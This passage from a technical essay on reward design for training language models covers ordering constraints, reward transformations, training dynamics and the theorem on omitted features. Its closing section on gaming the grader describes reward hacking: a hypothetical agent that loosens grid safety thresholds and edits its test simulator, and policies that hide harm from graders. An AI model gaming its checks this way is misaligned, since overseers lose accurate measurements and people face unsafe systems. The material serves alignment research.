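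*On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* reports similar behaviour in six Llama models trained directly on preferences. After a single training step, the chosen response's score sometimes fell and the rejected response's score sometimes rose. According to the paper, a guarantee for individual scores is highly unlikely in language models, because its sufficient condition involves a matrix with a row for every possible response.

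Some linear models do have this stronger guarantee. Fageot and colleagues prove that adding a comparison in favour of $y$ never lowers its score if the features form a "diffusion embedding". Put the features of all the responses into a matrix $X$ with one column per response. The condition is that for every $\lambda > 0$, the inverse of $X^{\top}X + \lambda I$ has no positive entries off the diagonal and each of its rows has a positive sum. For $y$ and $z$ above, the inverse is

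$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2+5\lambda}\begin{pmatrix} 4+\lambda & -2 \\ -2 & 1+\lambda \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row has a negative sum when $\lambda < 1$, so the count of severe elements fails the condition.

A model passes if it puts each response in one class and adds a score for the class to a separate score for the response. A model also passes if its only features are "at least one severe element", "at least two" and so on. With these features, the new comparison in the example changes only the weight of "at least two", so the score of $y$ stays at 0 and the score of $z$ falls to −0.40. However, the model has learned nothing about the first severe element, so it still gives $y$ the same score as the harmless response.

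When Fageot and colleagues drew features at random for 2 to 15 responses, the guarantee usually held if there were many features per response and rarely if there were few. Because a language-model reward has far more possible responses than features, adding a comparison to correct one violation may move the scores of other responses in either direction. A builder who adds one should therefore repeat the paired-text audit after retraining.

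## Training a language model against an ordered reward

A reward model with no ordering violations ranks comparable responses correctly. If developers draw several responses and keep the one with the highest score, only the order matters. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this kind of selection. Reinforcement learning raises the policy's average reward, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

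### The same order can favour different policies

Suppose two policies answer questions like the one about the barking dog, and the reward is $h - 5s$. The cautious policy always gives a harmless answer with $h = 5$. The bold policy gives a harmless answer with $h = 8$ 80% of the time, and an answer with $h = 4$ and one severe element the other 20%. The cautious policy's average reward is 5, and the bold policy's is $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 6.2$.

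Multiplying every negative reward by 10 and leaving the others alone is an increasing transformation, so every pair of responses keeps its order and the reward still satisfies monotonicity and both pairwise conditions. But the bold policy's average falls to $6.4 - 2 = 4.4$, which is now lower than the cautious policy's.

An unconstrained policy that maximised reward would give the answer worth 8 every time under either reward. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because each update affects the policy's answers to many prompts and the standard objective penalises drift from the starting model. The builder therefore has to choose the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

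### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the gaps from a stated goal. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference's reward. The trained policy should produce each response in proportion to its original probability times its probability of being good. Since the optimal policy multiplies original probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$ for a reward $u$, setting $\beta = 1$ gives

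$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

$u$ rises almost one for one with $r$ well below the reference and flattens above it. If one response beats the reference 99.9% of the time and another beats it 99% of the time, training on the raw reward raises the probability of the first relative to the second by a factor of about 10, whereas training on $u$ raises it by a factor of only 1.01. The smaller factor is more sensible because a learned reward model can hardly distinguish two such responses.

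The reference has to depend on the prompt because scores are not comparable between prompts, so a curve that bends at a fixed score would bend at a different level of quality on each one. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, the policy did worse than with the raw reward. For harmlessness, they used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference, and for helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards.

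Adding several transformed rewards makes the total behave like a logical "and":

$$\sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}}) = \log \prod_i \sigma(r_i - r_{i,\mathrm{ref}})$$

If the judgements on each property are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good in every respect. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases. The transformed sum favours the balanced response, which is $0.81/0.4455 \approx 1.8$ times as likely to be good on both. The balanced response is still more likely to be good on both if the judgements are not independent, because its chance is at least 80% and the other's is at most 45%.

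In experiments with small Google models, policies trained on the transformed sum beat those trained on a weighted sum of raw rewards at every amount of drift from the starting model. The main judge was a larger model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the reward models' errors. The transformed sum also did better when the researchers used it to select the best of up to 191 responses. Transforming a single reward can't affect which response is selected, but transforming several rewards before adding them changes the order of the totals.

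Applying a log-sigmoid to each margin before summing can break an ordering constraint. Suppose a response with $m$ mild and $s$ severe elements has a margin over its reference of $1 - 2m$ for mild harm and $4 - 3s$ for severe harm. In the raw sum, each severe element lowers the reward by 3 and each mild one by 2. After the log-sigmoid, the first mild element lowers it by 1.00 and the first severe element by only 0.30, because a harmless response starts far above the severe reference, where the log-sigmoid is nearly flat. Each term is still monotone, but the total fails the swap test because replacing a single mild element with a severe one raises the reward. A builder can avoid this by combining the two harms into one ordered penalty and transforming only the result.

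### Transformations from the theory of utility

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good whose first units are extremely valuable and whose further units add less and less. With a threshold $\tau$ for an acceptable score, a penalty factor $a$ and a curvature $\gamma$, the transformed reward is

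$$T(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] a\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

For $\gamma = 1$, the upper part becomes $\ln(r - \tau + 1)$. With a threshold or reference of 5, both transformations reverse the original preference for the bold policy over the other one described above.

| | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Utility-inspired ($\gamma=1$, $a=2$) |
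|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, $h=5$ | 5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Harmless, $h=8$ | 8 | −0.05 | 1.39 |
| One severe element, $h=4$ | −1 | −6.00 | −12 |
| Average, cautious policy | 5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Average, bold policy | 6.2 | −1.24 | −1.29 |

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. A language model then compared the trained policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the sum of the untransformed rewards. On harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, and the new policy won 75% of the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, it scored 0.61 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness. Without the doubled penalty below the threshold, the helpfulness score fell to 0.27 because the policy began to dodge questions. Without the flattening above the threshold, the harmlessness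 score fell to 0.57 and the helpfulness score rose to 0.59.

An appendix result makes these figures hard to trust. In one run, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed the helpfulness reward instead, with $\gamma = 0$, $a = 1$ and $\tau = -3$. With these settings the formula only adds 3 to every reward, so it cannot change which policy is best. Yet this run also won 75% of the decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Differences between training runs may therefore be as large as the reported improvement.

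The fixed threshold is also questionable for rewards learned from comparisons, for the same reason that a constant reference failed in the log-sigmoid experiments. It makes more sense for a combiner that uses only measured features, because the same grades then give the same score on every prompt.

### What ties do to training

Fitting often pools neighbouring severity levels, as in the earlier example, where levels 1 and 2 both received 0.625. When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the starting model. If the starting model produced level 2 twice as often as level 1, the trained model will too. The outcome can be worse if the reward also counts helpfulness, because training then favours the more helpful of the tied levels. If more severe responses tend to be more detailed, and so score higher on helpfulness, training will favour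 them.

A minimum gap $\delta$ between levels restores the pressure. It multiplies the odds of the milder response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a builder who wants those odds to rise by a factor of $k$ needs

$$\delta = \beta \ln k$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.05 used earlier multiplies the odds by 1.65, and multiplying them by ten requires a gap of 0.23. Four gaps of that size between five levels add up to 0.92, while the fitted scores spanned only 0.675, from 0.225 to 0.9. The builder's choice of gap would then determine most of the reward, and the ratings would have little influence.

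Setting a minimum gap assumes that the levels differ in severity by at least that much. It also determines how much helpfulness one level of severity is worth. If a point of helpfulness is worth 0.1, a gap of 0.23 means giving up 2.3 points of helpfulness to move down one level. The grader must also be able to tell the levels apart. If it confuses two levels a quarter of the time in each direction, the average gap in the policy's reward is half the intended one. Finally, any later transformation must preserve the gap. Four points above the reference, the log-sigmoid has a slope of 0.018, which would shrink a gap of 0.05 to about 0.001.

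### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues studied how fast a policy improves, using the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent responses. A tied pair adds nothing to this average, and a correctly ordered pair with a tiny gap adds almost nothing. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. A perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than an almost completely inaccurate one if it barely separates the responses that the policy is likely to give.

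To test this, researchers used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on several substitutes scaled to be comparable. One kept the true order of all responses but compressed the gaps between them, giving a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 but correctly ordered only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. The perfectly ordered reward improved the policy significantly more slowly. Across the six rewards, the true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. With longer training, the true reward under the inaccurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. The exact correlations shouldn't be taken as general, because there were only six rewards and one was built to demonstrate the effect.

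Variance also depends on what the policy produces. If one response in 1,000 contains a severe element and the penalty is 5, the penalty contributes $0.001 \times 0.999 \times 25 \approx 0.025$ to the variance. Helpfulness with a standard deviation of 2 contributes 4. Training will therefore optimize almost entirely for helpfulness, even though the reward orders the harm correctly. Prompts that provoke the harm more often give the penalty more influence.

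### Which wrong orders harm training

Misrankings also differ in their effects. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy in which a response's score before normalisation, its logit, changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A response that scores below $V$ loses ground. If the reward model ranks one bad response above another and both score below the average, the mistake usually does little damage, unless one of them is in truth the best response available.

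Errors on very rare responses also matter little at first, but the theorem applies only to responses below a certain probability, and that limit shrinks exponentially with training time. This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a response that began with a probability of 1 in 10,000 came to dominate the optimal policy.

Some reward errors even help training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre response's logit rises at $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ and the best one's at only $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a very long time. Wrongly giving that response a low reward lets the policy reach the best one sooner.

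Shang and colleagues turned this into a measure they call harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a wrong order if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models of up to about 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as the ground truth. The new measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. These correlations are too weak for choosing a reward model, but the measure can still help decide which violations to fix first: those in which the worse response scores above the policy's average.

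The same analysis suggests that a middle tier can keep a policy from learning to reach the top one. In one experiment, a response had to satisfy two formatting constraints, each worth 0.5. When the model already satisfied one far more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one, while a reward given only for satisfying both taught it both. A policy that nearly always judges the user when it refuses could get stuck in the same way on the "less good" tier. Moving that tier's score closer to the bottom tier's keeps the order and makes the policy less likely to get stuck there. But a policy that almost never reaches the top tier may learn nothing without partial credit, as with the all-or-nothing reward for tool-using agents.

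### The theorem on omitted features

Even if the gaps are well chosen and the grader makes no mistakes, a reward that rises with every measured feature still encourages the policy to increase those features at the expense of anything unmeasured. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove under what conditions this must lead to a bad outcome.

In their model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and their utility $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Trade-offs between attributes arise from a resource constraint $C \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The optimiser receives a proxy reward that is continuous and strictly increasing in fewer than $L$ attributes, and it eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

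If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured one, which would increase the proxy.

An omitted attribute falling to its floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be harmless. The main theorem adds the condition that, for any utility level $u$, the states with $C \le 0$ and $U \ge u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any $u$, any such proxy and any omitted attribute, optimisation eventually drives utility to $u$ or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. The proof takes the state with the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least $u$. Lowering the omitted attribute frees resources to raise the proxy further, so the optimiser must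 eventually reach states with utility below $u$. If the condition fails, the guarantee does not hold for some proxy.

For example, let $h$ be graded helpfulness and $k$ be ungraded candour about what the response leaves uncertain. Let the utility be $U = h - 2^{-k}$, subject to $h + k \le 10$. The starting point is $h = k = 5$, where $U \approx 4.97$.

| Floor of $k$ | Final $h$ | Final utility |
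|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| −3 | 13 | 5 |
| −4 | 14 | −2 |
| −5 | 15 | −17 |

Optimising the incomplete reward still leaves people better off than at the start if the floor is 0 or −3, but worse off if it is −4 or lower.

An ordered reward closely fits the theorem's description of a proxy, because the theorem assumes the proxy is strictly monotonic in the measured features. Harm counts are a partial exception because, unlike helpfulness, they have a natural stopping point. A response can't contain fewer than zero severe elements, so once the policy reaches zero, it can't gain more reward from that feature by sacrificing anything else.

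### Replies to the theorem

**More features.** The theorem holds as long as one attribute is missing, so adding features cannot remove the problem in the limit. It does change which attributes remain exposed, and a builder should first measure those that could fall furthest. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, doubt that patching will suffice. They accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after finding it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Under their assumptions, the information that a safe reward must contain is at least

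$$\frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\varepsilon\big)$$

bits. Here $p$ is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome, $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable value, and $\varepsilon$ is slightly above the value expected from optimising an unrelated reward. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with those success probabilities. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits. One comparison label carries at most one bit.

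The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about another. A second version lets knowledge carry over within groups of outcomes but not between them. An ordering constraint assumes the opposite, because a known order on one feature holds for every combination of the others. The bound therefore has little bearing on the features a builder has measured and ordered, though it may well apply to the ones left out.

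**Bounded or diminishing rewards.** The log-sigmoid never exceeds zero, but it is strictly increasing, so the theorem still applies to a policy that optimises it fully. By contrast, if the reward in the example stops rising at $h = 8$, the policy can reach this cap with $k = 2$ and a utility of 7.75. The cap alone doesn't keep $k$ that high, so something else, such as the penalty for drift, has to.

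**Limits on optimisation.** With all resources in use, utility in the example rises until $h \approx 10.5$, where it is about 9.1, and then falls. Stopping there gives higher utility than full optimisation when the floor is −3, −4 or −5. With a floor of 0, $h$ cannot pass 10, so full optimisation never reaches the point where utility starts to fall. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, under a mild condition, however little information a designer can supply, some combination of reward and optimisation pressure does better than a policy chosen without any information. Their result doesn't help find that combination. Since nobody measures $k$, a builder can't tell from the reward when to stop and needs separate human evaluations during training.

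**Updating the reward.** Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning the gain in utility per unit of resources. Utility then improves as long as the system changes the world slowly enough and never lowers an attribute without using the freed resources. People must also be able to observe every attribute, including those the reward omits, and to stop the system. In the example, people would have to notice that candour is falling and add $k$ to the reward before $k$ falls far below zero.

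### Gaming the grader

A policy can also raise its reward by changing the grader's measurements. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its reward is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns to reduce the outage count, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The reward is correctly ordered in both measurements, but they no longer measure safety.

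Language models show milder forms of this. Wang and colleagues found that policies trained on raw rewards formatted more answers as lists, which raised helpfulness scores, and told more users to consult a doctor or lawyer, which raised harmlessness scores. Their transformation reduced both habits, probably because it increases the reward only slightly for further gains once a score is high. Maura-Rivero and colleagues saw smiley faces, stock closing phrases and, in one answer about culture, a long medical disclaimer.

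Flattening the top of the reward does less to keep the policy from hiding harm, because the incentive to hide it comes from the penalty. If each severe element lowers the reward by 5, the policy gains 5 whether it removes the element or words it so that the grader misses it. Doubling the penalty doubles both incentives. A builder who widens the gaps should therefore have people, or a different grader that played no part in the reward, check samples from the trained policy, and compare their count of harmful elements with the original grader's. If the original count falls during training while the independent count does not, the policy is learning to hide harm, and the builder should repair the grader before raising the penalty.
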